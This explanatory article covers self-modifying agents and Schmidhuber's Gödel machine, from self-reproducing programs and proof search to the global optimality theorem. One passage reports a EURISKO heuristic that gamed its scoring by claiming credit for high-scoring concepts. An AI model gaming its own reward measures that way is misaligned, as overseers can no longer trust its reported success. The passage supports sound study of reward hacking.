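# Total self-reference in self-modifying agents: what changes when a system can read and rewrite all of its own code

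## What does total self-reference mean?

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that acts in some environment and can alter its own code while it runs. Most such programs can alter only part of themselves. For example, a learning program adjusts its stored numbers or rules but not the procedure that makes the adjustments. An agent has total self-reference if it can inspect, reason about and rewrite all of the software it started with, including the procedure that decides which rewrites to accept. The main formal model of such an agent is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. A Gödel machine rewrites its code only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

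A simple delivery robot might choose its streets from a fixed table that lists which way to turn at each corner. The table is its policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes, and experience doesn't change it. A better robot estimates the travel time for each street and corrects the estimate after every trip, say by moving it one tenth of the way towards the time just measured. Its policy improves with experience. But the programmer chose the "one tenth", and if that is a poor choice for a city where traffic changes by the hour, the robot will keep correcting its estimates poorly for as long as it runs.

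A robot with more control over its code can edit the formula as well. It might change one tenth to one half, or replace the averaging with a traffic forecaster that it writes itself. Some procedure, called a gate, then has to accept or reject each proposed rewrite. For example, the gate might test the new formula on last month's trips and accept it if the predictions improve. If the robot cannot change the gate, it is still a fixed-code agent, meaning an agent with some learning, search or checking procedure that it cannot change. Self-reference becomes total only when the robot can rewrite the gate too.

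The term comes from Schmidhuber. His paper *Gödel Machines*, on whether consciousness is useful for solving problems, calls these machines self-aware because all of their behaviour is "open to introspection, and modifiable". The definition concerns only software, so we can set aside the claim about consciousness. Even the procedure that generates the proofs is part of the initial code, so it can be analysed and changed like everything else. Not every change is allowed, however, and a rewrite of the test that approves changes must first pass the current version of that test.

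### How a program can contain its own text

To reason about all of its code, an agent needs a complete description of that code, and the description has to sit somewhere inside the agent. This looks impossible at first. The description would have to describe itself, and that part would need a description in turn, and so on without end. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, once as data and once as instructions. The following two lines of Python print exactly themselves:

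```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`, with `%r` marking where a quoted copy of the template belongs. The second line replaces `%r` with that quoted copy and prints the result. (Inside the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) There is no regress because `s` holds a template from which the program can be rebuilt, rather than the whole program.

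The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for any computation, not only for printing. His recursion theorem states that for any computable procedure Q that takes a program text and an ordinary input x, there is a program e that, given x, does exactly what Q does when given e's text and x. A programmer can therefore write "let t be the text of this program" anywhere in a program, and a finite program that carries out the instruction exists.

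The proof uses the same method as the Python example. For any program text t, let D(t) be the text of a program that takes an input x and runs t on t and x. Let m be a program that takes a text t and an input x, builds D(t), and runs Q on D(t) and x. The program we want is e = D(m). Given x, e runs m on m and x; m then builds D(m), which is e, and runs Q on e and x.

*Machine Self-Reference*, a University of Delaware web page that traces program self-reference back to Kleene, gives a more visual version. A robot with a transparent front stands before a mirror and copies the mechanism it sees onto a board. The copy is complete, but it doesn't have to contain a further copy because it is outside the robot. How the robot then uses the copy depends entirely on how it was built. The page also reports a result by Jim Royer on control structures, the devices that determine what a program does next.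 Neither self-reference nor the ordinary "if-then-else" can be built from the other alone, but together they are enough to build every control structure.

The Gödel machine needs a description of its hardware as well as its code. Schmidhuber (2003) writes in *Gödel Machines* that putting both inside the initial program is "no fundamental problem", because software can include a program that prints that software.

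### Formal systems, proofs and utility

A description is of little use to an agent that cannot draw conclusions from it. A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and inference rules for mechanically deriving further statements, called theorems. For example, a tiny system that writes numbers as strokes has `|+|=||` as its only axiom. Its two rules let us add a stroke to either number on the left if we also add one on the right. Applying the rule for the first number to the axiom gives `||+|=|||`, or 2 + 1 = 3.

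The proof of that theorem is just a string of symbols, made up of the two lines in order. A program can check it by comparing shapes, without knowing what the strokes mean, so a machine can search for proofs by generating strings and testing each one.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is much stronger than the stroke system. Any string can be coded as a number, much as a computer file can be read as one long binary number, so PA can express statements about programs and proofs, including proofs in PA.

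A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if all its theorems are true, which is a stronger condition. Suppose we change the stroke axiom to `|+|=|||`. Every theorem is now wrong by one, but no theorem contradicts another because the language has no sign for "not". Similarly, an axiom might state that a processor multiplies two numbers in one clock cycle when it takes three. The theory might well still be consistent, but an agent that relied on it would approve rewrites based on false running times. Whether axioms about a machine are sound depends on the machine, while their consistency can be studied without looking at it.

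For a statement φ, the provability statement □φ is the arithmetical statement that a proof of φ exists in a given theory. If φ is "2 + 1 = 3", then φ is about numbers, but □φ is about strings, because it means that some number codes a valid proof whose last line is "2 + 1 = 3". We establish □φ by producing such a proof. If φ is "2 + 1 = 4" and the theory is PA, then □φ is false as long as PA is consistent, because PA proves "2 + 1 ≠ 4".

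The soundness schema for a theory consists of the statements "if φ is provable, then φ", or □φ → φ, for every φ. It expresses trust in the theory. Löb's theorem, from 1955, severely limits which of these statements a theory can prove about itself.

An agent also needs a standard by which one future counts as better than another. A utility function is a formal rule that gives each possible future a number, which the agent tries to make as large as it can. Schmidhuber's typical example is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life:

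u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and T is the time when the machine's life ends. E_μ is the expected value under μ, a possibly unknown probability distribution that describes how the environment reacts.

The formula also covers ordinary computing problems. For finding a short round trip through a network, Schmidhuber gives a single reward at the deadline, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best trip found by then. A 50 km trip scores 0.02 and a 40 km trip scores 0.025. For settling a mathematical conjecture, the reward is 1/t, where t is the time needed to produce and verify the answer, so the machine gets a larger reward if it speeds up its own search.

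### Reading, proving and changing

Saying that a system "has access to its own code" may mean that it can read the code, prove things about it, or change it. People often don't distinguish between these meanings.

The two lines of Python above can only reproduce their own text. There are also limits to what a running program can read about itself. Schmidhuber gives the example of the instruction pointer, the part of the machine that records which instruction comes next. A routine that tries to copy the pointer changes it many times before the copy is complete. The program may still be able to deduce the pointer's value at a given moment by analysing the code, but it may be unable to observe or deduce some other quantities.

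To prove something about its own code, an agent needs the code and axioms describing what each instruction does on the hardware. It must then search for a proof, and the search may fail. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent theory that contains arithmetic and has a mechanical list of axioms leaves some true statements unproved. An agent that can read all of its code may therefore still be unable to determine whether a particular edit would help. Conversely, a theorem prover could prove a bound on its own running time without having permission to change any of its code.

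Changing its own code is easier for a program than reading it or proving things about it. A program that flips random bits in its own memory modifies itself without reading or proving anything, and will usually crash. More sensible designs make a change and then measure what happens. The Gödel machine does all three, since it derives theorems from a description of its own code and uses them to decide on changes.

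Some things stay fixed even when a system can rewrite all of its own code. In Schmidhuber's model, a hardwired transition function F determines the machine's state at each cycle, so that s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)). All the software is part of s, so a rewrite can replace every instruction in the program, but the processor will still execute the new instructions according to F. The hardware also runs the clock and reserves the storage where input from the environment arrives, and no rewrite can write to either. This restriction matters because the machine reads its deadlines from the clock and receives some of its rewards as input.

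The boundary is not completely rigid, because the machine's outputs can affect the world outside it. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. The laws of physics would still apply to that hardware.

### Self-modifying learners before 2003

Programs that edit their own methods long predate the Gödel machine. In *EURISKO* (1983), Douglas Lenat described a program that stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so that heuristics could modify other heuristics. EURISKO designed the fleets that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Lenat also let the program edit its own main control loop, but reported that such edits had "always resulted in bugs".

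Lenat did much of the gate's work himself, reviewing the results after every twelve hours or so of machine time and removing heuristics that seemed invalid. He later credited the first tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The journalist George Johnson (1984) described one failure in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Each concept carried a score for its worth and the name of its creator, and heuristics could edit these records, which were used to measure their own success. Lenat noticed that one new heuristic's score kept rising, and found that all it did was look for high-scoring concepts and enter its own name as their creator.

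EURISKO helped inspire Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). The thesis proposed that a learner should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. For that, the learner needs a representation of itself that lets it "introspect and manipulate all of its relevant parts", which is close to the later definition. The thesis acknowledged that its experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the day were too weak to make one likely. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) then applied the idea to neural networks, with a design in which a network could observe its own connection weights and run and improve its own procedure for changing them.

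The success-story algorithm of the 1990s added a systematic test. Schmidhuber (2011) explains in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the agent stays ready to undo any earlier self-modification if reward per unit of time has not increased since. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) give the details in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. Before each change, the learner saves to a stack the old version of whatever it is about to alter. At certain checkpoints, it calculates the average reward per time step since each surviving group of changes began. If these averages do not rise from the oldest group to the newest, the learner undoes the newest group and repeats the test until they do.

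Suppose a learner changed its policy just after steps 100 and 200. Its total reward was 10 at step 100, 30 at step 200 and 60 at step 300. At step 300, its average reward per step is 0.20 since the start, 0.25 since step 100 and 0.30 since step 200, so the learner keeps both changes. If the total at step 300 were only 45, the averages would be 0.15, 0.175 and 0.15, and the learner would undo the later change and keep the earlier one.

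In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues had a learner search a maze for growing sets of goals. After each success, it raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. After the fifth goal, this fitted the policy too closely to that goal's shortest solution. When too much time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm backtracked by undoing the apparently harmful changes, which made the sixth goal easier to find. When the learner carried its experience over from one set of goals to the next, backtracking cut the total search from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. At the end, 63 changes remained in force, compared with 996 without backtracking.

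The learning rule in that experiment was fixed. In a second version, the researchers built the policy from small instructions that could also modify the policy, so the learner could change how it learned and even influence when the checkpoints came. It still could not rewrite the comparison of averages, which makes it a fixed-code agent. That comparison is also based only on a single past history, and it relies on the assumption that whatever has survived so far will remain useful. In the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber made the test for accepting changes part of the rewritable code and required a proof before each change, whereas the success-story algorithm judged changes by the rewards that followed them.

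## How does a Gödel machine prove and carry out a rewrite of itself?

In Serious Science's short lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber explains that any traditional computer becomes a Gödel machine once it loads special software, and that it gains no computing power other computers lack. One part of the software works on the machine's task, while another searches for proofs that a rewrite would be useful.

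### The parts of the machine

The machine runs in cycles, numbered from t = 1 to T, the end of its lifetime. Its entire memory at cycle t is one string of bits, s(t), and the state of its environment is Env(t). Schmidhuber names a few parts of the string. The hardware keeps the current cycle number in `time` and adds one to it each cycle. The latest input from the environment is in `x`, which changes only after a program requests new input, so that the program has time to copy the old one. The output is in `y` and might be a control signal for a robot's motors. The software is in `p`, and p(1) is the version the programmer installs at the first cycle.

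The program p(1) contains a problem solver, e(1), which turns inputs into outputs. The solver can be any known method, even a poor one. For the delivery robot, it might be the original rule for correcting travel-time estimates. The rest of p(1) is a proof searcher with its axioms. A fixed fraction of the cycles goes to e(1), and the rest go to the proof searcher. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview with a member of Schmidhuber's group, describes the same arrangement as a Solver and a Searcher running in parallel, with a Scheduler that divides the time between them. The Searcher can rewrite all three.

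The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, each of which outputs a proof. A proof technique can read any part of the machine's state s, including the code of the initial program p(1), but it can write only to a small reserved area. That area contains scratch space and two variables: `proof`, which holds the theorems derived so far, and `switchprog`, which holds a candidate program for rewriting the machine. A single bit, `switchbit`, starts at 0. Once it becomes 1, nothing can stop the machine from handing control to the current `switchprog`.

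Unlike a proof technique, a switchprog can overwrite everything in s except the parts that only the hardware or the environment can set, such as `time` and `x`. The machine therefore needs to decide only whether one bit should be 0 or 1, however many rewrites are possible.

A Gödel machine decides whether to rewrite itself by comparing values of the utility function u, usually the expected sum of all rewards from the current cycle to cycle T, when the machine's life ends. In the earliest version, the sum stopped at the expected end of the machine's life instead of the actual end, which can give a different result. Suppose a machine earns 1 per cycle and is equally likely to live for 10 or 30 cycles. Its expected total is 20, but a sum that stops at the expected lifespan of 20 cycles gives 15, because it leaves out the last ten cycles of the longer life. Schmidhuber also allows other utility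 functions, such as reward in the worst case or reward per unit of time.

### What the axioms describe

To prove anything about its future reward, the machine needs axioms about itself, its surroundings and its goal. There are six kinds.

| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the state changes from one cycle to the next | The instruction pointer increases by 1 unless there is a jump |
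| Reward | The costs of computations and actions, and the inputs that count as rewards | An input of `11` in bits 17 and 18 adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | Known limits on how inputs depend on earlier outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and arithmetic | Standard arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and operations on strings | The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 |
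| Initial state | The contents of memory at cycle 1 | Bits 7 to 9 of s(1) are `010` |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | The formula for u |

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, writes the first example out for a machine with a 64-bit instruction pointer. With num(…) for the number that a string of bits represents, the axiom is:

∀t ∀n: [ 0 < n < 2⁶⁴ − 1 ∧ 1 < t < T ∧ num(s₁:₆₄(t)) = n ∧ s₆₅(t) = '0' ] → num(s₁:₆₄(t+1)) = n + 1

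Here s₁:₆₄ is the first 64 bits of the state, which hold the pointer, and a 0 in bit 65 means the program isn't about to jump to another address. Under those conditions, the pointer is one higher in the next cycle. With similar axioms for every instruction, a proof can follow step by step what any program, including the proof searcher, does to memory.

The environment axioms can be as weak as the assumption that some unknown but computable probability distribution generates the inputs, or strong enough to predict every input exactly. Stronger axioms make more rewrites provable but are also more likely to be false. If the delivery robot had an axiom that traffic repeats exactly every week, it could prove that a fixed timetable beats its forecaster, and it would install the timetable even if the axiom was wrong.

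A Gödel machine can prove exact theorems about an uncertain environment, because the theorems can be about probabilities. One of Schmidhuber's examples is the theorem that if certain bits of the state and the input have given values, then in some cycle within the next 15,597, the probability of a particular six-bit input is above 99.8%.

Uncertainty about the hardware is harder to deal with. The axioms above describe a processor that never makes mistakes, but real ones occasionally do. Schmidhuber suggests treating the hardware as probabilistic too, which he thinks may be the most realistic approach. No theorem would then be certain, and the procedure for verifying proofs would have to account for the chance of error. He works out the details only for deterministic hardware.

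The initial-state axioms describe the machine's own code. A short program in p(1), the axiom scheme, takes a number n and computes the nth axiom. A written list of axioms covering the whole memory would not fit inside it, because an axiom such as "bits 7 to 9 of s(1) are `010`" takes up far more than the three bits it describes. To compute axioms about s(1), the program needs the text of p(1), which includes the axiom scheme itself. It can rebuild that text from a template, just as the two-line Python program rebuilds itself, so the machine's complete description of itself takes up little room.

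Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, start from this kind of self-description. They use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code inside a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software) and can then modify that code. They prove that such programs are equivalent to Gödel machines in the rewrites they make, under the paper's own definition of equivalence.

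Schmidhuber points out that many theorems about the machine's behaviour can be proved without exact knowledge of its initial state. For instance, a proof that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one requires the code of both routines but not the contents of the rest of memory.

### The six instructions for building proofs

A proof technique can do ordinary arithmetic and define functions in its scratch space. To work on a proof or propose a rewrite, it has six special instructions. The first two are enough to derive theorems from axioms:

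- `get-axiom(n)` adds the nth axiom to `proof`.
- `apply-rule(k, m, n)` applies the kth inference rule to theorems m and n and adds the result to `proof`.

Suppose that axiom 12 is A, axiom 40 is "if A, then B", and rule 1 is modus ponens, the rule that derives B from those two statements. A three-line proof of B would look like this:

```
get-axiom(12)         theorem 1: A
get-axiom(40)         theorem 2: A → B
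apply-rule(1, 1, 2)   theorem 3: B
```

If the technique tries to apply a rule where it doesn't fit, the machine interrupts the technique and adds nothing. No other instruction except `state2theorem`, which records observations of memory, can write theorems into `proof`. Invalid steps therefore can't get in, and the machine doesn't need to check the finished proof. This guarantees only that the theorems follow from the axioms and observations, so a false axiom can still lead to false theorems.

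`delete-theorem(m)` removes theorem m from `proof`. Later steps can no longer use the theorem, but deleting it frees memory, so a proof can be longer than the memory available to store it. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* gives a shorter version of the design without this instruction.

`set-switchprog(m, n)` copies bits m to n of the scratch space into `switchprog`. A technique can therefore assemble a rewriting program as ordinary data and then make it the current candidate. Only `check()` can run that program, and only if the last theorem in `proof` is a target theorem.

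### The target theorem and the switch

A target theorem has this form:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁) ]

The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1') stands for the state at time t₁ with `switchbit` set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The inequality means that running the current switchprog at time t₁ gives a higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is and continuing to search. The right-hand side covers everything the unmodified machine might still do, including finding a better switchprog later, and this is the basis of Schmidhuber's claim that such rewrites are globally optimal.

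Schmidhuber originally wrote the theorem with two variables: if `switchbit` = 1 implies that u is Q¹, and `switchbit` = 0 implies that u is Q², then Q¹ > Q². This doesn't work if "implies" has its usual meaning in logic. The bit has only one value at t₁, so the implication for the other value is true whatever number its Q is, and Q¹ > Q² can't follow. The later papers avoid this problem by comparing two hypothetical states.

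A proof only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the short time it takes, without knowing how much reward the machine will eventually earn.

In another of his examples, a machine gets a reward each time it presses a lever. Its initial solver begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. A simple switchprog would abandon the set-up and press the lever as fast as possible for the rest of the machine's life. No later discovery could earn more per cycle, and every cycle of delay loses reward, so the proof is short. In most real tasks, nobody knows the highest possible reward, and it is much harder to prove anything about what further searching would achieve.

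The theorem mentions a time because the value of a rewrite depends on when the machine makes it. If a rewrite takes 10,000 cycles and then saves one cycle in ten, it pays for itself only if the machine has more than about 100,000 cycles left. Matching the theorem to its required form and setting the bit also take time. When a proof technique calls `check()`, the following happens:

1. The routine tests whether the last theorem in `proof` is a target theorem. If not, no switch takes place.
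2. It tests whether there is enough time to set `switchbit` before the clock reaches t₁, and exits if there isn't.
3. It sets `switchbit` to 1.
4. It reads the clock repeatedly until t₁ has passed, so that the bit really is 1 at t₁, as the theorem assumes.
5. It transfers control to `switchprog`.

Suppose t₁ is 5,000,000 and the first three steps take 2,000 cycles. If `check()` starts at cycle 4,990,000, it sets the bit by cycle 4,992,000 and waits. If it starts at cycle 4,999,000, it exits, and the machine can't use the proof even though every step is valid. A proof technique therefore has to choose a t₁ that leaves enough time to finish the proof without making the machine waste much of its lifetime waiting.

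The proof also has to predict what will be in memory at t₁. Schmidhuber suggests doing this in two parts. The technique first proves that at t₁, `switchprog` will contain a particular string, such as `011010`, and p will still be p(1). This prediction leaves the value of `switchbit` open. The technique then proves that the target theorem holds if memory has those contents, and derives the theorem by modus ponens.

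After the switch, the switchprog might replace p completely, or it might change a single subroutine, set `switchbit` back to 0 and return control to p, which then continues from where it stopped.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >. A machine using it would make a change as soon as it proved that the change would do no harm. This makes more rewrites acceptable, including ones that achieve nothing.

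### Reading a memory that keeps changing

The remaining instruction, `state2theorem(m, n)`, reads bits m to n of the current state and adds what it finds to `proof` as a theorem with a time label. If a technique calls `state2theorem(6, 9)` at cycle 7,770,000, the result might be

s₆:₉(7775555) = '1001'

The time on the label is 5,555 cycles after the call because the instruction must first make a preliminary check and read the clock, which is changing.

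Without this instruction, a technique could establish the present contents of memory only by starting from s(1) and deducing the effect of every cycle since. That would fail for inputs from an environment that the axioms don't fully predict. Observation also often takes less computation than deduction, because running a program may be the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

Memory can change while the instruction is reading it, which can produce a false reading. Suppose a four-bit counter goes from `0111` to `1000`, and the reader copies one bit at a time from the left. If it copies the first bit before the change and the other three after it, it gets `0000`, a value the counter never had. This false reading would enter `proof` as a theorem. It might contradict another theorem about the counter, and since every statement follows from a contradiction in standard logic, the machine could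 then "prove" that any rewrite is useful.

The instruction pointer changes too fast for a program to copy directly. The hardware can instead save a copy of such fast-changing variables every c cycles in a reserved part of memory, where programs can read recent values. This does not cover variables that the reading routine itself uses, such as the pointer to the next bit it will copy. For these, `state2theorem` first runs a fixed test of whether the requested bits might change while the rest of the instruction runs, and adds no theorem if they might.

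Steunebrink ran into the same problem when designing a programming system for Gödel machines. Most automated reasoning methods assume that the data stay fixed during reasoning, which is false when the data include the reasoner's own internal state. By default, his system interrupts a process before inspecting it. According to MIRI, it can also resume the process immediately and keep a pointer to its state, so that a program can observe the changes caused by its own observation. The default is safer for proofs because the state stays fixed while it is inspected.

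People can also help the machine through `state2theorem`. The axioms might allow it to accept specially marked inputs as theorems without proof. A mathematician could then type in a useful result, and a very short proof technique could copy it into `proof`. Schmidhuber notes that such help can greatly speed up the search but may be dangerous. Whoever controls that input could also supply a false theorem, and the machine would accept it.

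### How the search divides its time

Most proof techniques never produce a target theorem, and many never stop running. The searcher can't identify the useful ones in advance, so it needs a way to try them all without getting stuck on one that never stops. Schmidhuber's solution is Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which applies the universal search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973.

BIOPS starts with an initial bias, a probability P(w) for each proof technique w that determines how much time the technique gets. A simple choice is P(w) = K^(−l), where K is the number of different instructions and l is the number of instructions in w. Short techniques then get much more time than long ones. No complete technique is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

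BIOPS searches in phases. In phase i, it runs every technique w with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) until the technique halts, makes an error or has used 2^i × P(w) steps. It then undoes everything the technique wrote, using a stack where it saved the old value of each memory cell before the first change to that cell. The success-story algorithm uses a stack in a similar way, but BIOPS restores the memory after every trial, whether or not the technique seemed promising.

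Suppose a technique w has probability 2^(−10) and needs 1,000,000 steps to prove a target theorem and call `check()`. BIOPS first runs w in phase 10, for one step, and doubles its step limit in each later phase.

| Phase | Steps allowed for w | Most steps used in all phases so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 2,097,150 |
| 29 | 524,288 | 1,073,741,822 |
| 30 | 1,048,576 | 2,147,483,646 |

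The technique runs out of time in phase 29 and succeeds in phase 30. Because the probabilities add up to at most 1, all the techniques together use at most 2^i steps in phase i. The total for phases 1 to 30 is therefore at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^30, or just under 2^31, which is about 2,000 times as many steps as w needed. A factor of 1,024 comes from 1/P(w), and roughly another factor of two comes from repeating the search in every earlier phase. Undoing the changes takes additional time, but not much more than running the techniques.

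If w needs f(k) steps for a problem of difficulty k, BIOPS needs at most a constant times f(k)/P(w), so the slowdown doesn't grow as the problems get harder. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the same kind of bound for universal search in general. The universal solver's time on a problem x is at most 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x), where T_A(x) is the time the best specialised program A needs and ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits.

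This constant can be enormous. If the technique in our example had a probability of 2^(−50), it would not finish until phase 70, and the bound would be about 2^71 steps, or roughly 75,000 years at a billion steps per second. The theoretical guarantee would still hold, but the machine's lifetime would almost certainly end before the technique finished.

Searching through programs is still much faster than searching through proofs. If a proof is 1,000 bits long, trying all strings in order of length may take about 2^1000 attempts. But long proofs often repeat steps, perhaps once for each cell in a block of memory, and a short program with a loop can write them. If a 30-bit technique can produce the proof, the technique's probability is about 2^(−30), and BIOPS will find the proof far sooner.

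Proof techniques can read the clock, the inputs and other parts of memory that change, so a technique that works in one phase might fail in the next. Earlier versions of universal search assumed that a program gives the same result whenever it runs. Here, the guarantee applies only to techniques that succeed whenever they start. For example, such a technique could calculate a suitable t₁ from the clock, or wait for a particular input that keeps coming back.

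If the first rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, the searcher can reuse proof techniques that worked. Schmidhuber does this with his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which stores each successful technique so that later ones can copy it, edit it or run it as a subroutine. The solver then spends half of its time on techniques that begin with the most recent successful one, and the other half on fresh starts. If the old proofs don't help with the new task, the search is slower by only a constant factor.

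The programmer can shorten the first search too, by adding useful theorems about the searcher's behaviour to the initial axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber doesn't specify which theorems to add.

### What kinds of rewrite to expect

One of the simplest rewrites would change how the machine divides its time between e and the proof searcher. For instance, if little of its lifetime remains, the machine might prove that it would get more reward by giving the proof searcher's cycles to e.

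The machine might also modify only e. If e already stores some memories of past events, the machine might prove that e should carry out experiments to learn more about the environment, then use the results to earn more reward. For example, the delivery robot could try an unfamiliar street. Even if the trip turned out to be slow and the robot went back to its old route, the experiment could still have been worthwhile given what the robot knew beforehand.

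The machine can also change its axioms. If it keeps deriving the same theorem from them, it can save time by adding that theorem as an axiom. It can also replace its utility function or the target theorem, but only after proving that the replacement is better by the old standard.

Schmidhuber thinks most machines are more likely to speed up parts of the proof searcher, or change the order in which it tries techniques by changing the probabilities in P, than to give up searching for proofs. If a rewrite raised the probability of a useful technique from 2^(−50) to 2^(−20), that technique's share of the search time would grow about a billionfold. He also thinks such limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than complete ones. A proof about one subroutine can treat the rest of the software as unchanged, whereas a proof about a new program has to cover everything the program does.

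In some environments, the best rewrite removes the proof searcher. Suppose a machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever as fast as possible forever. Any cycle it uses to search for proofs is then wasted, so it may delete most of its original software, including the code it used to justify the deletion. It can't make another proof-based rewrite after that, so the proof has to show that pressing the lever is best for the rest of the machine's lifetime.

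## Is a provably useful rewrite the best one, and does it keep the agent's goal?

A Gödel machine makes the first rewrite for which it proves a target theorem, rather than collecting several candidates and picking the best. According to Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, it still can't cut itself off from a larger improvement by accepting a small one, which is the usual risk of greedy methods.

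### The theorem and its proof

Schmidhuber assumes that the machine's theory is consistent and can express the utility function u. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

Let S be the expected utility if `switchbit` is 1 at time t₁, so that the machine switches. Let W be the expected utility if the bit is 0, so that the machine waits. The proof has four steps:

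1. `check()` runs a switchprog only after the machine has proved S > W.
2. If the machine waits, its old software keeps running, and that software includes the proof searcher. W therefore includes the rewards from every rewrite that the searcher would later find and carry out.
3. Suppose a much better rewrite would turn up soon, so that waiting would be at least as good as switching. Then S ≤ W, and the target theorem is false.
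4. The theory doesn't prove false target theorems, so the machine doesn't switch.

The weak point is step 4, because a consistent theory can still prove some false statements.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left and earns one reward each time it completes a 10-step routine. Every rewrite takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing and the search pauses. At all other times the search runs in parallel without slowing the routine. The current switchprog would shorten the routine to 5 steps. After another 200,000 steps, the search would find a rewrite that shortens it to 2 steps.

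| Choice | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never rewrite anything | 1,000,000 / 10 | 100,000 |
| Wait for the 2-step routine | 200,000 / 10 + 790,000 / 2 | 415,000 |
| Switch now and delete the searcher | 990,000 / 5 | 198,000 |
| Switch now and keep the searcher | 200,000 / 5 + 780,000 / 2 | 430,000 |

A greedy test that compared only the old and new routines would accept the switchprog that deletes the searcher, since 198,000 is almost twice 100,000. The target theorem compares 198,000 with 415,000 instead, so the theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. If the switchprog keeps the searcher, switching scores 15,000 more than waiting.

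That margin depends on when the better rewrite would arrive. If the machine switches now, it gains one extra reward for every 10 steps of search, but it loses 5,000 rewards because the 2-step routine later runs for 10,000 fewer steps. Waiting would be better if the 2-step rewrite were less than 50,000 steps away, so the machine has to rule that out to prove the target theorem. It could simulate its own searcher, but that would usually take longer than letting the searcher run. A shorter proof would need some general fact, such as a minimum length for any proof technique that could find the better rewrite.

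### One level instead of many

A learning program might have a second program that improves its learning method, a third that improves the second, and so on. The top level stays fixed no matter how many levels there are. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine collapses all these "meta-levels" into one.

Suppose a rewrite changes only the order in which the searcher tries proof techniques. This earns no reward directly, but it might help the machine find a better searcher, which then finds a better problem solver, which earns more. The utility function adds up the rewards until the end of the machine's life, so S already includes any such later gains. The machine therefore needs no separate standard for improvements to how it improves itself.

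Schmidhuber writes that the proof shows the change to be good for all later self-modifications that it affects. This is true of their combined effect on expected utility, but not of each one separately. For example, a machine might delete its proof searcher to press a lever faster. The target theorem for that rewrite can be true even though the rewrite makes all later proof-based rewrites impossible.

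He gives a similar answer to the worry that a later rewrite might ruin the machine. The proof for the first rewrite must account for everything the new software will do, including the rewrites it will accept. This is difficult because the machine has to reason about proofs that its successor hasn't found yet.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't imply that the machine finds the best program. In the example, a 2-step routine installed at the start would earn 495,000, more than any available choice. Schmidhuber states that the optimality is relative to the initial proof searcher the programmer chooses. Suppose the programmer chose a searcher that tries one proof technique and then stops. Waiting would then be worth only 100,000, and the machine could accept the rewrite worth 198,000 that deletes the searcher. This rewrite would be "globally optimal" in the theorem's sense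 because the searcher would never have found anything else.

A machine that never proves a target theorem also satisfies the Global Optimality Theorem, however bad its code is. Schmidhuber acknowledges that some combinations of environment and utility function make every target theorem unprovable. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, so for those problems there is no best program to find. Schmidhuber replies that a Gödel machine ignores improvements it can't prove useful, and that humans face the same limits of provability.

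The relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting. Schmidhuber applies it to an agent whose fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route in every detail, but it may easily prove that it should leave now and decide the details on the way. The drawback is that a machine could also swap two equivalent subroutines back and forth, as long as the swaps don't reduce its reward.

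*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a self-improvement program for language models is equivalent to a Gödel machine, which extends both versions of the guarantee to that program. As with the Gödel machine, the guarantee holds only relative to the searcher, the axioms and the utility function.

### Is consistency enough?

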